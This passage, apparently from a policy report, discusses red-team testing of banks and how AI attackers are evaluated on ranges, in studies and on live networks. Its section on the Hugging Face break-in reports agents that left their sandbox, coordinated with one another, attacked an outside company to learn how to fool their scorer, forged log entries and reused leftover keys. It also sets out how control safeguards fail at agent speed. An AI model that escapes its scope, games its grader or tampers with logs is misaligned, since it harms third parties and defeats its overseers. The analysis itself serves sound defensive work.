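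An authority that published totals would have to count flags captured without help separately, since only one of Veldhuis's three was.

### Why the results are hard to generalise

The tested firms aren't a random sample, because regulators pick those whose failure would do the most damage. These firms tend to be large and probably spend more on security than an ordinary company, but they also have more systems to defend. *Lessons Learned and Evolving Practices of the TIBER Framework for Resilience Testing* (Hielkema and Kleijmeer, 2019) describes how the Dutch programme began with institutions that the authorities had already designated as critical. Some of the leading ones had experience with red teams and volunteered for the pilot. Results from such firms may not apply even to other banks.

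The American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics* concludes that it is hard to tell whether British or American banks are more secure, partly because British regulators don't reveal individual banks' results and American regulators have no equivalent test.

Leg-ups and lists of successful techniques also make firms look easier to attack than they are, while short deadlines and bans on bribery and threats have the opposite effect. Because the sizes of these effects are unknown, nobody can say whether the results overstate or understate how easy firms are to attack.

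Firms may also have reasons to arrange an easy test. In *FSR 50* (2025), published by Austria's central bank, the OeNB, Richter and Wellischowitsch of the OeNB fear that firms will do the minimum and try to "pass" now that the tests are compulsory. They also warn that test managers, worried about being blamed after a real attack, may give supervisors unnecessary details. Firms would then write their reports to hide weaknesses, which would make supervisors still more suspicious. They recommend strict rules on what test managers may share.

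They also warn against hiring a company that helped to build the firm's defences, since it may overlook its own mistakes or prefer not to expose them. A firm might choose such a company innocently, because an existing contract makes the test easier to hide. The article gives no data on how common any of this is, so it is better evidence of insiders' worries than of actual events.

Despite these limits, the British, German and American testers agree on a good deal. They worked under different rules and for different clients, but in all three countries they got further by exploiting weak or exposed passwords and deceiving employees. Secrecy or the choice of firms is unlikely to explain this entirely. The evidence is strong enough to show that skilled testers can get deep into some important organisations by ordinary means, but not to estimate how likely they are to succeed against another organisation.

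### Whether testing makes firms safer

Testing firms again could show whether they improve, but none of the authorities' public reviews follows the same firms from one test to the next. Such a comparison would also be hard to interpret. If Veldhuis's testers captured three flags this year and only one three years later, the bank might have improved, or the second team might have been less skilled, had a harder target or received fewer leg-ups.

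The Bank of England strongly encourages firms to change providers between tests, and its regulators will question those that don't. A new team brings different methods, which helps find new weaknesses, but also makes it harder to tell whether a change in the score came from the defenders or the attackers. A firm could keep some comparison between tests by having the new team repeat a few techniques from the previous test before starting its own attack.

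CISA's tests provide some evidence of improvement within a single exercise. At the federal agency, response times for known techniques improved during the three months of open cooperation, and the agency later removed more than 30% of the accounts its software used to run services. At the infrastructure operator, the testers created new administrator accounts without triggering an alert, because the alert was switched off. The operator switched it on, the testers repeated the step, and the alert appeared. These repairs are real, but the people involved knew about the testers by then, so the repairs don't show that the defenders would do better against another surprise attack.

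It is even harder to tell whether tested firms suffer fewer real breaches, and there seems to be no published comparison. Counting breaches could mislead, because large banks attract more attackers than small ones, and a bank's record could look worse after a successful test if improved monitoring finds intrusions it would previously have missed. Researchers could compare payment institutions just above the EU's €150 billion threshold with those just below it, but there are few such firms and serious breaches are rare.

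There is better evidence that scrutiny affects budgets, though it comes from a cyber resilience stress test that the ECB ran in 2024 without a red team. *ECB concludes cyber resilience stress test* (2024), from Malta's financial regulator, the MFSA, explains that banks had to respond to a fictitious attack that had already got past every preventive measure and severely affected their core databases. According to the Cyprus Mail's *ECB cyber test sparks major shift in bank defences* (2026), spending on cybersecurity then rose by 45% on average, and by 81% at banks that had previously spent too little for their level of risk. The banks faced no fines, and their results were not to be published. A threat-led test might have a similar effect, since it also shows a bank's weaknesses to its board and supervisor, but higher spending doesn't necessarily mean fewer successful attacks.

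### Occasional tests or continuous ones

Some practitioners think firms would gain more from testing themselves continuously. After the 2025 review, Carl Hunt, a director at the consultancy Beyond Blue, called CBEST tests "limited point in time assessments" and pointed out that many of the weaknesses had recurred for years. Hunt's proposed alternative, quoted in Rowe's *Bank of England on cyber defences*, combines automated testing of security controls with monitoring of threats and of progress on repairs.

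The disabled alert at the infrastructure operator supports his argument. If someone at Veldhuis accidentally switched off a similar alert a month after a test, the bank might not find out until the next test, nearly three years later. A program that created a dummy administrator account every night and checked for the alert would find the fault within a day.

But automated tests are much worse at finding failures in how people work together. A nightly program wouldn't have revealed that the federal agency's administrators were investigating an intruder without telling the security operations centre. Such tests would also be hard to keep secret for long, because analysts would learn to recognise an attack that took much the same form every night.

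Regulators reply that the tests are for learning. The Dutch and German central banks and the Central Bank of Ireland's *Threat Intelligence-based Ethical Red Teaming (TIBER)* all describe them this way. This is a good answer to the complaint that a single test can't show that a bank is secure all year, because the test was never meant to certify that. It is less convincing as an answer to the complaint about recurring weaknesses, because regulators should then be able to show that firms learn from the tests, and the public reviews don't show this.

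The reply also applies better to some schemes than to others. Hielkema and Kleijmeer contrast the Dutch central bank's original role as a convener with the British programme, which was driven by supervisors and aimed at compliance. Now that the EU's tests are compulsory too, firms may find it harder to treat them mainly as a way to learn.

In practice the two sides are fairly close. Hunt considers external tests a valuable addition to a firm's own testing, and the Bank of England calls good security a continuous effort rather than a one-time exercise. They mainly disagree about what a firm should spend money on next, which should depend on the firm's weaknesses. Frequent automated checks would help a firm whose alerts keep breaking, but one whose staff don't always read their alerts, as happened at the federal agency, would first need to change its daily routine.

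## How AI attackers are tested now

Researchers test AI attackers on puzzles, on artificial networks and occasionally on live networks. The best models now do very well on the first two. But there seems to be no published trial in which an AI attacked a live organisation whose defenders didn't know about the test.

### Puzzles

The simplest tests are capture-the-flag challenges. For example, an AI model may have to exploit a deliberate flaw in a small website to find a hidden piece of text. Evaluators can run hundreds of these challenges cheaply and score them automatically. But each challenge covers only a small part of an intrusion, and the task reveals from the start that there is a flaw to find.

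*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) reports that success rates on such puzzles rose from 6% to over 75% within twenty months. Once most models solve nearly all the puzzles, the scores can't be used to tell which model is better. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, from the American research institute RAND, warns that this point may be near and recommends tests with active defenders.

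Models have improved much faster at some hacking skills than at others. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities, compares that OpenAI model with the older GPT-5.6 Sol on short tasks. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% at finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85% for the older model, and 100% on simulated network attacks, up from 94%. At avoiding detection, it scored 52%, up from 51%. A model's success at breaking in is therefore weak evidence that it can also stay hidden.

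### Cyber ranges

A cyber range is an artificial network for attack exercises, with no real business on it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced AI models, has published a series of results from its cyber ranges. AISI says the attacker already has access to the network when the exercise begins, so its ranges leave out the forged emails and phone calls that start many real intrusions.

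In a range called The Last Ones, the model has to steal data from a protected database inside a simulated company. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) divides the attack into 32 steps and 9 milestones. The model must explore the network, steal passwords, move between machines and work out how unfamiliar programs function. It can use up to 100 million tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. A second range, Cooling Tower, simulates a 7-step attack on an industrial control system.

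*Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on these two ranges. Each doubling of the token budget added about the same amount of progress, with no sign of levelling off. A low score may therefore mean only that the evaluators stopped the model early.

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). The table adds later results from AISI and, for the newest range, from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

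| Published in 2026 | Range | Model | Runs completed successfully |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| April | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| May | Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
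| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Ten runs are too few to compare models precisely. The rise from 3 to 6 successes between the two versions of Mythos Preview could easily be due to chance. Even a model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed in 12 runs out of 12 about 5% of the time.

The Last Ones and Cooling Tower had no defenders or defensive software, and a model could set off any number of alarms without lowering its score. After the first Mythos result, AISI said it aimed to simulate defended networks with real-time incident response, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*.

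### Zero Energy

AISI has carried out part of that plan with Zero Energy, its hardest range so far. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that, unlike The Last Ones, the range has no planted route for the attacker. It therefore has no fixed number of steps. AISI spent five months building it with the security company SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design.

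*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a range that imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research, with separate account systems for its corporate, management and research networks. The models started on a machine with network access but no login. AISI told them only to recover the scrambled password of the main administrator account on the research network. To recover it, they ran experiments on the protected services and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its earlier ranges.

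GPT-6.2 Astra's runs took a median of 15.4 hours and cost a median of $168, and the fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes. GPT-6 Astra's runs took a median of 42.6 hours and cost a median of $429. AISI switched off both models' safeguards against hacking, so the results measure the models' capabilities rather than what a member of the public could get them to do.

Zero Energy had software that automatically looks for malicious activity on each computer. But it had no security operations centre, and neither people nor AI systems responded to the attack. Three other weaknesses also helped the models:

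- AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, because it didn't work well in the simulation.
- The computers lacked recent security updates.
- A mistake in the router's settings let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer servers, as AISI had intended.

In other ways a real company might be easier to attack. Zero Energy had no employees who could fall for a forged email, and no forgotten old servers.

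Irregular saw no successful attacks by GPT-6 Astra on "fully hardened targets", yet the same model solved AISI's hardened network in every completed run. The results most likely differ because the targets did. "Hardened" has no fixed meaning, and AISI's network was weaker than its designers intended.

Criminals may soon have similar abilities. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares a model that Anthropic released in June with one that a Chinese company published in November, which anyone can download and modify. The two performed about equally well on three new ranges with stronger security than the early ones, though neither completed AISI's hardest range.

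### What success on a range leaves open

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (July 2026) discusses what the early range results mean for banks. The Bank considers it notable that recent models completed both The Last Ones and Cooling Tower, because doing so requires sustaining a long attack. But it points out that these networks were small and undefended, so success there "does not on its own show" that models can reliably attack well-defended targets in the real world.

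The Bank also cites a May 2026 report by METR, an independent evaluator of AI models. METR concluded that AI companies' internal agents could plausibly install or copy themselves without approval, but not robustly. The Bank takes this as a sign that the best models still struggle to work reliably and covertly, though it acknowledges that METR was not directly testing hacking.

It also warned firms not to assume that these limits would last, and Zero Energy partly confirmed the warning five months later. A well-defended bank has a network that is hard to break into and people who detect and remove intruders. Zero Energy provides evidence about breaking into a better-protected network, but almost none about getting past people who respond.

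This could make a large difference. Suppose a model always completes a 32-step attack on an undefended range. On a defended network, each step also carries an independent chance, *p*, that someone notices and stops the attack for good:

chance of completing the attack = (1 − *p*)³²

| Chance that defenders stop the attack at each step | Chance that the model completes it |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
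| 1% | 72% |
| 5% | 19% |
| 10% | 3% |

The model's range score would be 100% in every row. Real attackers can return by another route, as Veldhuis's testers did, so the true figures would probably be higher. But a range without defenders gives no way to estimate *p*.

### The ARTEMIS study

In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) had AI agents and ten human professionals attack the same live network. It belonged to the computer science department of a large research university and contained about 8,000 computers and other devices, some reachable from the public internet.

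Every tester received a student's account and an identical virtual machine. The professionals earned $2,000 each and could work for up to ten hours over four days. The researchers ran six existing AI agents and two versions of their own system, ARTEMIS. In ARTEMIS, a supervising model assigns tasks to helper agents, and another component checks their findings. Up to eight helpers worked at once in the study. One version used OpenAI's GPT-5 throughout, while the other used a mixture of models as supervisor and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 for the helpers. Both versions ran for 16 hours, but the researchers counted only the first ten.

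Lin and colleagues scored each valid flaw and added up the results:

total score = sum of (technical complexity + severity) over all valid flaws

Severity ranged from 1 to 8 points. Complexity combined how hard the flaw was to find and to exploit. Testers who confirmed a flaw without exploiting it lost a fifth of the exploitation points instead of gaining them all.

| Tester | Valid flaws | Total score |
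|---|---|---|
| Best human | 13 | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS, mixed models | 9 | 95.2 |
| Second-best human | 8 | 90.0 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 6 | 53.2 |
| Codex, GPT-5 | 4 | 38.6 |
| Lowest-scoring human | 3 | 25.4 |
| CyAgent, GPT-5 | 4 | 19.4 |

The mixed version of ARTEMIS outscored nine of the ten professionals. Its high rank doesn't depend much on the scoring formula, because this version would still have come second on severity alone and third on either complexity or the number of valid flaws alone.

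The software around a model greatly affected its results. GPT-5 scored 53.2 in ARTEMIS but only 19.4 in CyAgent. Two other agents, Claude Code and MAPTA, refused the task, although ARTEMIS used the same underlying models without a refusal. An evaluator who tests a model with only one set of tools could badly underestimate it.

Lin and colleagues compare ARTEMIS, at $18 an hour, with a professional at $60. The $18 rate is for the GPT-5 version, which beat only half the professionals. The version that came second cost $59 an hour, about the same as a professional.

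ARTEMIS also made mistakes that a person would easily avoid. It reported that it had logged in with default passwords when the website had sent it back to the login page. It struggled with programs that need a mouse and a screen, so it missed a serious flaw that eight of the ten professionals found. But all the professionals gave up on an old server because their browsers would not open its page, while ARTEMIS broke in using a text command that skipped the browser's security check.

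### What the university's defenders did

The university's IT staff knew about the test and manually approved flagged actions that would normally have been blocked. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that "authentic defensive conditions were absent".

The study therefore shows that AI agents can find and exploit flaws in a real network with old and badly configured machines. It can't show whether they would have got that far if the defenders had been trying to stop them. The human testers had the same advantage, so the comparison between people and AI is more reliable than any estimate of how dangerous ARTEMIS would be. That comparison could still change on a defended network if one side was much easier to detect than the other. Counting each tester's flagged actions would be an easy first measure of this.

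The task also differed from a threat-led test in that the testers earned points for each flaw, while Veldhuis's testers had to reach particular systems. Lin and colleagues noticed that the best professionals used a flaw to get deeper into the network, whereas ARTEMIS tended to report it and move on. Moving on might be a weakness of the agent or a sensible response to the scoring.

The cooperation made the test safer. A researcher watched each agent at all times and could end its session by killing its program, shutting down its machine or cutting its connection. A member of the IT department monitored the network. The researchers saw no agent leave the agreed scope or do anything unsafe.

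The sample was too small for statistical tests, with only one scored run of each version of ARTEMIS. The models are also more than a year old, and newer ones would probably do better.

### Trials with active defenders

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues added defenders to cyber ranges, but the defenders were also AI agents. The researchers ran the same attacks with and without defenders. On one network of 6 computers and another of 30, the attacker captured every flag without a defender and none against the best defence. In a military scenario, the number of computers it compromised fell from 16 to zero. In a simulated business, it compromised 45% fewer computers and needed about three times as long.

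These results suggest that scores from undefended ranges can be very misleading, but the study didn't measure stealth. The defending agents could repair flaws during the attack, so an attacker could fail because its route had been closed, even if nobody had noticed it. The defenders also had nothing else to do, which makes them more like a team warned of an attack than an ordinary night shift. Several of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which sells security AI, and the study includes one of its models.

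That model did badly in the business scenario, which makes the study more credible. It detected the attacker ten times faster than a larger model did, but it failed to change stolen passwords and locked itself out. The attacker took over 11 of the 13 computers, the same number as with no defender.

At CIDeX, a cyber defence exercise held in 2025, human defenders faced attacks that AI helped to design. *AEGIS* (2026) describes the system the organisers used, which finds attack routes through a practice network. Participants rated its scenarios about as believable and challenging as those written by people. However, human experts selected and finished the attacks, and the participants knew they were in an exercise. The ratings are therefore evidence about the scenarios' use in training, and they don't show whether an AI attacker could get past the participants unnoticed.

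AISI came closer to ordinary conditions when it ran several models against a staging copy of its own systems. The copy had exactly the same detection and defences as the live version. Every model found weaknesses worth fixing. A staging copy is safer to attack than a live system, but it lacks most of the everyday activity in which an intruder could hide.

Commercial claims are harder to assess. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by Booz Allen, a consultancy that sells cyber security services, reports that a leading model can carry out a complete attack on "a real network". A real network may have no one defending it, so the phrase alone is weak evidence that the model can succeed against defenders. Companies such as XBOW also sell autonomous AI testing, but Lin and colleagues point out that XBOW's technology is closed, which makes it hard for outsiders to study.

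### What real attacks show

Criminals don't announce their attacks, so real intrusions are the main evidence of how AI attackers fare against people who have had no warning. In September 2026, British officials had not seen a rise in attacks comparable to that year's record number of software fixes (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). By November, the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-driven attacks since September, with incidents in several sectors (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

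The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses these attackers exploited were new. AI mainly made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. Some organisations were therefore vulnerable to familiar methods, much like the firms in the CBEST reviews.

Over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also got into real systems by accident during security evaluations. One of these break-ins was in July at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In most cases the models used basic means, such as passwords left exposed. The developers can at least check their own records of what the models did, which investigators of a criminal attack usually can't.

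Incidents can't replace tests, because many attacks never come to light. Suppose criminals use an AI attacker against 1,000 companies. It fails at 900 without anyone noticing and gets into the other 100, of which 60 discover the intrusion. The attacker therefore gets in 10% of the time and stays hidden in 40% of those cases. But investigators hear only of the 60 discovered intrusions, so they might conclude that it always gets in and never stays hidden.

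Conditions also vary between attacks in ways that investigators can't control and often can't find out. They may not know which model the criminals used, how much a person guided it, or whether the attack started with a stolen password. One victim may have had an alert security team while another had nobody on duty. Nobody can repeat the attack with a human intruder to find out whether the AI made any difference.

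## Running an AI attacker under a control team

A testing company might offer to run Veldhuis's next compulsory test with an AI agent that would attack the bank's live systems. The control team would have to decide whether safeguards designed for human testers could also contain an agent. Regulators have started to discuss AI in these tests, but mainly because they want banks to be ready for criminals who use it.

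### What the authorities have said

In July 2026 the Bank of England was considering AI scenarios for its cyber tests, including CBEST and STAR-FS, according to UK Finance (2026), the financial industry's trade body. The Bank was especially interested in attacks that disrupt several firms at once and leave them little time to respond. A CBEST test attacks one firm, so it could measure how quickly that firm responds but not how it would cope while other banks were also disrupted.

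The Bank has firmer plans for a different exercise, its 2027 operational resilience stress test, which examines how firms would respond to serious disruption. Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) reports that the test will include threats from advanced AI.

The European Systemic Risk Board (2026), which monitors risks to the EU's financial system as a whole, issued a formal warning on 25 June that AI can produce a working attack on a software flaw in minutes or hours, which used to take experts days or weeks. The Board lists TIBER and threat-led penetration tests among existing testing frameworks, and it will consider whether such frameworks need to reflect these developments.

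On 7 July, the ECB wrote to the large banks it supervises about AI-enabled cyber threats and asked for action plans by 31 October. The law firm A&O Shearman's summary of the letter, *ECB requires significant institutions to address AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*, lists exercises for high-speed, high-volume attacks among the ECB's expectations, but no changes to threat-led tests. In *When machines attack*, a paper for the Bank for International Settlements, Yong (2026) argues that the newest models reduce the skill, time and money needed for a sophisticated attack. If so, threat intelligence providers have good reason to include attackers who use AI in their scenarios.

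None of these authorities appears to have proposed using a threat-led test to evaluate an AI model.

### Three uses of AI in a test

| Use | Who chooses each step | What the test measures |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating a criminal who has AI | Human testers | The bank |
| Giving human testers AI tools | Human testers, with the model's advice | The bank |
| Evaluating a model as the attacker | The model | The model, and also the bank |

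Veldhuis's testers could imitate a criminal who has AI by using ordinary scripts to try 20 routes into the bank at once at 3 a.m. The existing rules allow this, and it would suit a scenario-X, which doesn't have to follow the threat intelligence.

Testers might ask an AI model to explain an unfamiliar program, then decide for themselves what to do. They remain responsible for the attack and need to be careful about which of the bank's data they give the model. But a tester who approves every suggestion without reading it is in effect letting the model decide.

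Evaluating the model safely is harder. The testers have to let the model make its own decisions, because otherwise the result partly reflects their skill. But most of the safeguards in a threat-led test rely on people making those decisions.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was using ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit software flaws. ExploitGym is a set of 898 tasks that each require an agent to exploit one particular flaw to capture a flag. OpenAI ran the agents in environments it meant to be isolated, and switched off some safeguards to see the models' full abilities.

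METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, left one another messages on an internal server. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, mainly to learn how ExploitGym scored their work so that they could fool the scorer. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined it anyway.

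In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI describes several earlier signs of trouble.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Mid-May | Agents in training begin leaving messages for one another |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff trace it to an ExploitGym run and decide they don't need to stop it |
| 4–5 July | The agents overload the internal server. Staff discover that agents have taken control of it, and shut it down |
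| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cyber evaluations on a rebuilt server |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to investigate and connect the intrusion to its own agents |

In less than 13 hours, the agents went from running commands on one Hugging Face machine to having administrator-level access on several clusters of machines. They downloaded four private collections of code. KQED reports that Hugging Face detected and shut down the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI made the connection.

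OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warnings, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). METR's investigation didn't cover OpenAI's safeguards, so the explanation of why nobody stopped the agents comes mainly from OpenAI. Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI security at Meta, told Scientific American that the testing was "totally normal" but that the models had become capable enough for a failed evaluation to reach real systems.

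California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that it developed dangerous models without the necessary safeguards and misled the public about safety (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI company has identified.

Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) adds that Bonta accuses OpenAI of breaking the state's Unfair Competition Law and creating a public nuisance. He wants the court to order changes, take any profits from the alleged violations and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators it had lost control of agents in testing more than 80 times, but publicly disclosed only 27 cases. No court has ruled on these claims.

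Hugging Face had not agreed to a test, and nobody there knew whom to call. The incident is therefore poor evidence of what would happen under a good control team, but it shows how several of a control team's usual safeguards can fail.

### Which safeguards survive

Approving each stage of an attack depends on people having time to discuss it at their weekly or daily meetings. Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 events from the weekend-long intrusion, or about one every ten seconds, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). At this pace, an attacker would take about 60,000 actions between two weekly meetings, and a 13-hour attack could start and finish between two daily meetings.

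More actions also create more chances of an accident. Forty risky steps, each with a 0.5% chance of causing an outage, gave human testers an 18% chance of causing at least one. If an agent took 400 such steps:

chance of at least one outage = 1 − 0.995⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

The agent would have to be ten times as careful at each step to bring the risk back to 18%.

Instructions alone are not enough to keep an AI attacker within scope. A human tester who finds a connection to a card company's network has a contract, a career and a fear of prison to stop her from using it. OpenAI's agents had clear instructions about which flaw to use, but hundreds of them still attacked another company. At Veldhuis, an agent might decide that the easiest way to capture the flags is to break into the testing company and read the control team's plans.

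Difficult tasks seem to make this more likely. The 198 ExploitGym tasks that no model had ever solved were 22% of the total, but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on their message board. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to probe their surroundings the longer they worked. An agent that can't get from Veldhuis's office network to its payments network is in a similar position, so the control team should give it a leg-up or end the scenario fairly soon, rather than let it keep trying for weeks.

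Halts still work in principle, but people have to order them in time. At Veldhuis, the testers stopped 40 minutes after the first sign of a slow server. An attacker taking one action every ten seconds would take 240 actions in that time. OpenAI's staff had an alert two weeks before the break-in and chose not to stop the run, so faster alerts alone wouldn't have been enough.

Logs are less reliable if the attacker can change them. METR found that agents had put false entries in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. The entries were small, obvious tests, and METR couldn't rule out having missed subtler ones. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use, which is hard to reconcile with METR's finding unless those logs differ from the transcripts. Either way, Veldhuis would need a log recorded by equipment that the agent can't reach.

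Someone also has to read the log, which can be very long. METR had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, and relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them. The analysis used roughly $400,000 of computing credits in six days, and METR found the agents often unreliable. If an analyst at Veldhuis reported an intruder at 2 a.m., the control team lead couldn't search a log of that size by hand. She would need a tool that could look up the time, machine and account in seconds.

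Clean-up has the same problem, because testers rely on their log to know what to remove. On 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI model found secret keys that the earlier agents had left behind, and used them to regain administrator access. OpenAI rebuilt much of the affected infrastructure. A bank can't easily rebuild its payments network after a test, so it should limit what the agent can create and set any accounts it creates to expire automatically.

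### Replacements and their cost in realism

The Dubai Financial Services Authority's *Frontier and agentic AI* argues that an agent's effects depend on its access and the controls around it as well as its abilities. Veldhuis could replace some human judgement with controls that work at the agent's speed.

| Control | How it would work at Veldhuis | What it costs in realism |
|---|---|---|
| Technically enforced scope | All the agent's traffic goes through a gateway that blocks anything outside the agreed systems | The agent can't attack through suppliers or employees' private accounts |
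| Approval before risky steps | The gateway holds dangerous commands until a person agrees | The attack slows down, and the person improves the agent's decisions |
| Rate limit | The agent may take only a few actions a minute | The bank doesn't face the speed of a real AI attack |
| Independent stop | People outside the testing company can cut the agent's connection | Little, unless they use it often |
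| Bait outside the scope | A planted file or account stops the test if the agent touches it | Little, but a false alarm ends the attack |

A gateway is safer than an instruction, but it can have flaws. OpenAI's agents reached the internet through a service the company had provided so they could install software safely. OpenAI now puts its riskiest work behind two separate layers of network controls. If an agent had a 5% chance of getting through each layer, its chance of getting through both would be 0.25% if the layers were independent, but could still be 5% if they shared a flaw.

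A live bank is also harder to seal off than a laboratory. The attacker needs to reach real systems, which connect to suppliers, customers and other banks. Even if the gateway blocks the agent's own traffic to a card company, the agent might take over a bank server that the card company trusts. Veldhuis would have to restrict that server too, which might interrupt its normal work or alert its administrators.

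Approval takes a lot of time. If an agent takes 5,000 actions and 2% of them need approval, at ten minutes each, the 100 approvals would take nearly 17 hours. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours to complete a whole attack on AISI's hardest range, so adding the approvals would give the defenders roughly twice as long to notice the intruder.

A second AI model could review the commands faster. OpenAI tested its own reviewing model on records from the Hugging Face incident and found that the model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record. That result is encouraging for one safeguard among several, but not good enough for the only protection on a payments server.

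A rate limit can distort the result in either direction. It gives defenders more time to react, but it may also make the agent harder to notice, because a burst of failed logins is easier to spot than one failed login an hour. Evaluators should report the limit with the result, as they would a leg-up.

The independent stop reduces realism the least and would have been the most useful in July. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. Veldhuis could go further and have the gateway close automatically unless someone on the control team renews its permission every 15 minutes. The agent could then take at most about 90 actions after people stopped paying attention. But any programs it had left inside the bank might keep running, so they would need their own time limits.

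The testers could also make the model itself more cautious. In OpenAI's experiments, the instructions and software it uses in its products reduced a model's tendency to attack systems outside its task by a factor of more than 100. Criminals wouldn't use those instructions, so a bank that relied on them would be testing its defences against a more restrained attacker than the one it fears. That may still be sensible for a first live test.

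### Who would be responsible

The European rules are written for human testers. They call for CVs and references from five earlier tests, which a newly released model can't have. The sensible reading is that the company running the agent is the tester, and that its staff must meet the experience requirements. They would also have to understand the agent well enough to predict what it might do. The European Commission forbids "uncontrolled modification" of the tested firm's information and systems, and a test manager could reasonably ask whether an unpredictable agent's changes are controlled.

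The Commission's list of those who may know about a test doesn't include the company that provides the AI model. But if the agent runs on that company's computers, everything the agent reads passes through them, including passwords and perhaps customers' balances.

The provider's staff might also notice an attack on a bank and stop it, as DigitalOcean did when it suspended the account behind the DNC's false alarm. OpenAI's usual products include systems that block dangerous hacking requests before they reach a model. The testers therefore need the provider's permission as well as the bank's. Their contract should settle:

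- which safeguards the provider will switch off, and for how long
- which of its employees may know about the test
- whether it may keep the records or train models on them
- who can stop the agent

The bank would normally have to approve the provider as another company that handles its personal data. The test manager would also have to accept that the provider would know about the secret test.

Testers could avoid most of this by running a downloadable model on their own servers. No outside company would see the data or interrupt the attack, but no outside company could help stop it either. The result would also apply only to that model, which might be some months behind the best ones.

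Insurance cover is uncertain too. The Commission requires cover for misconduct and negligence, but an agent might crash a server even if nobody misbehaves and the testers take every reasonable precaution. An insurer could argue that the policy doesn't cover this, so Veldhuis should ask for written confirmation that it covers harm caused by an autonomous agent, including harm to other companies.

The California lawsuit may affect what counts as a reasonable precaution. Bonta calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). Even if a court disagrees about July 2026, a company that runs such an agent now would struggle to claim that an escape was a surprise. The case may not settle who pays when a testing company runs someone else's model against a bank, because OpenAI both developed the models and ran the evaluation. At Veldhuis,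 the developer, the testers and the bank could each blame the others.

### Whether a bank may lend its staff to an evaluation

Veldhuis could justify deceiving its analysts because the test protects its customers. That argument is weaker if the main purpose is to learn about a model. The benefits would then go largely to the model's developer, governments and other possible victims. Veldhuis's analysts would still lose sleep, and its customers would bear the risk of an outage.

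The public could still benefit a great deal. If the evaluation showed that a model could rob a well-defended bank, its developer might delay the release or strengthen the safeguards. Much medical research could also benefit the public, and researchers still need an ethics committee's approval and usually the participants' consent. An evaluation that aims to produce general knowledge about a model looks much more like research than an ordinary security test does, so the bank should get an independent ethics review even if no law requires one.

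The legal basis for using personal data may not cover sharing it with the developer either. The bank's duty to test itself covers the data the test needs, but giving a developer recordings of how a helpdesk clerk responded to its model serves a different purpose. Veldhuis could give the developer only a summary of the agent's actions, with no names, messages or recordings.

Four conditions would make the arrangement easier to justify. The bank should learn at least as much about its own defences as it would from human testers. It should tell staff in a general notice that secret tests may involve AI and may serve research. The agent shouldn't deceive individual employees, since the control team can give it a foothold directly (a "leg-up"). And someone with no stake in the model should decide whether the benefits outweigh the risk.

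A developer ought to cover the bank's extra costs, but a large fee could tempt the board to accept a risk that its customers wouldn't. A supervisor shouldn't press a bank to host such an evaluation as part of a compulsory test, because that pressure could have the same effect.

### Safer hosts

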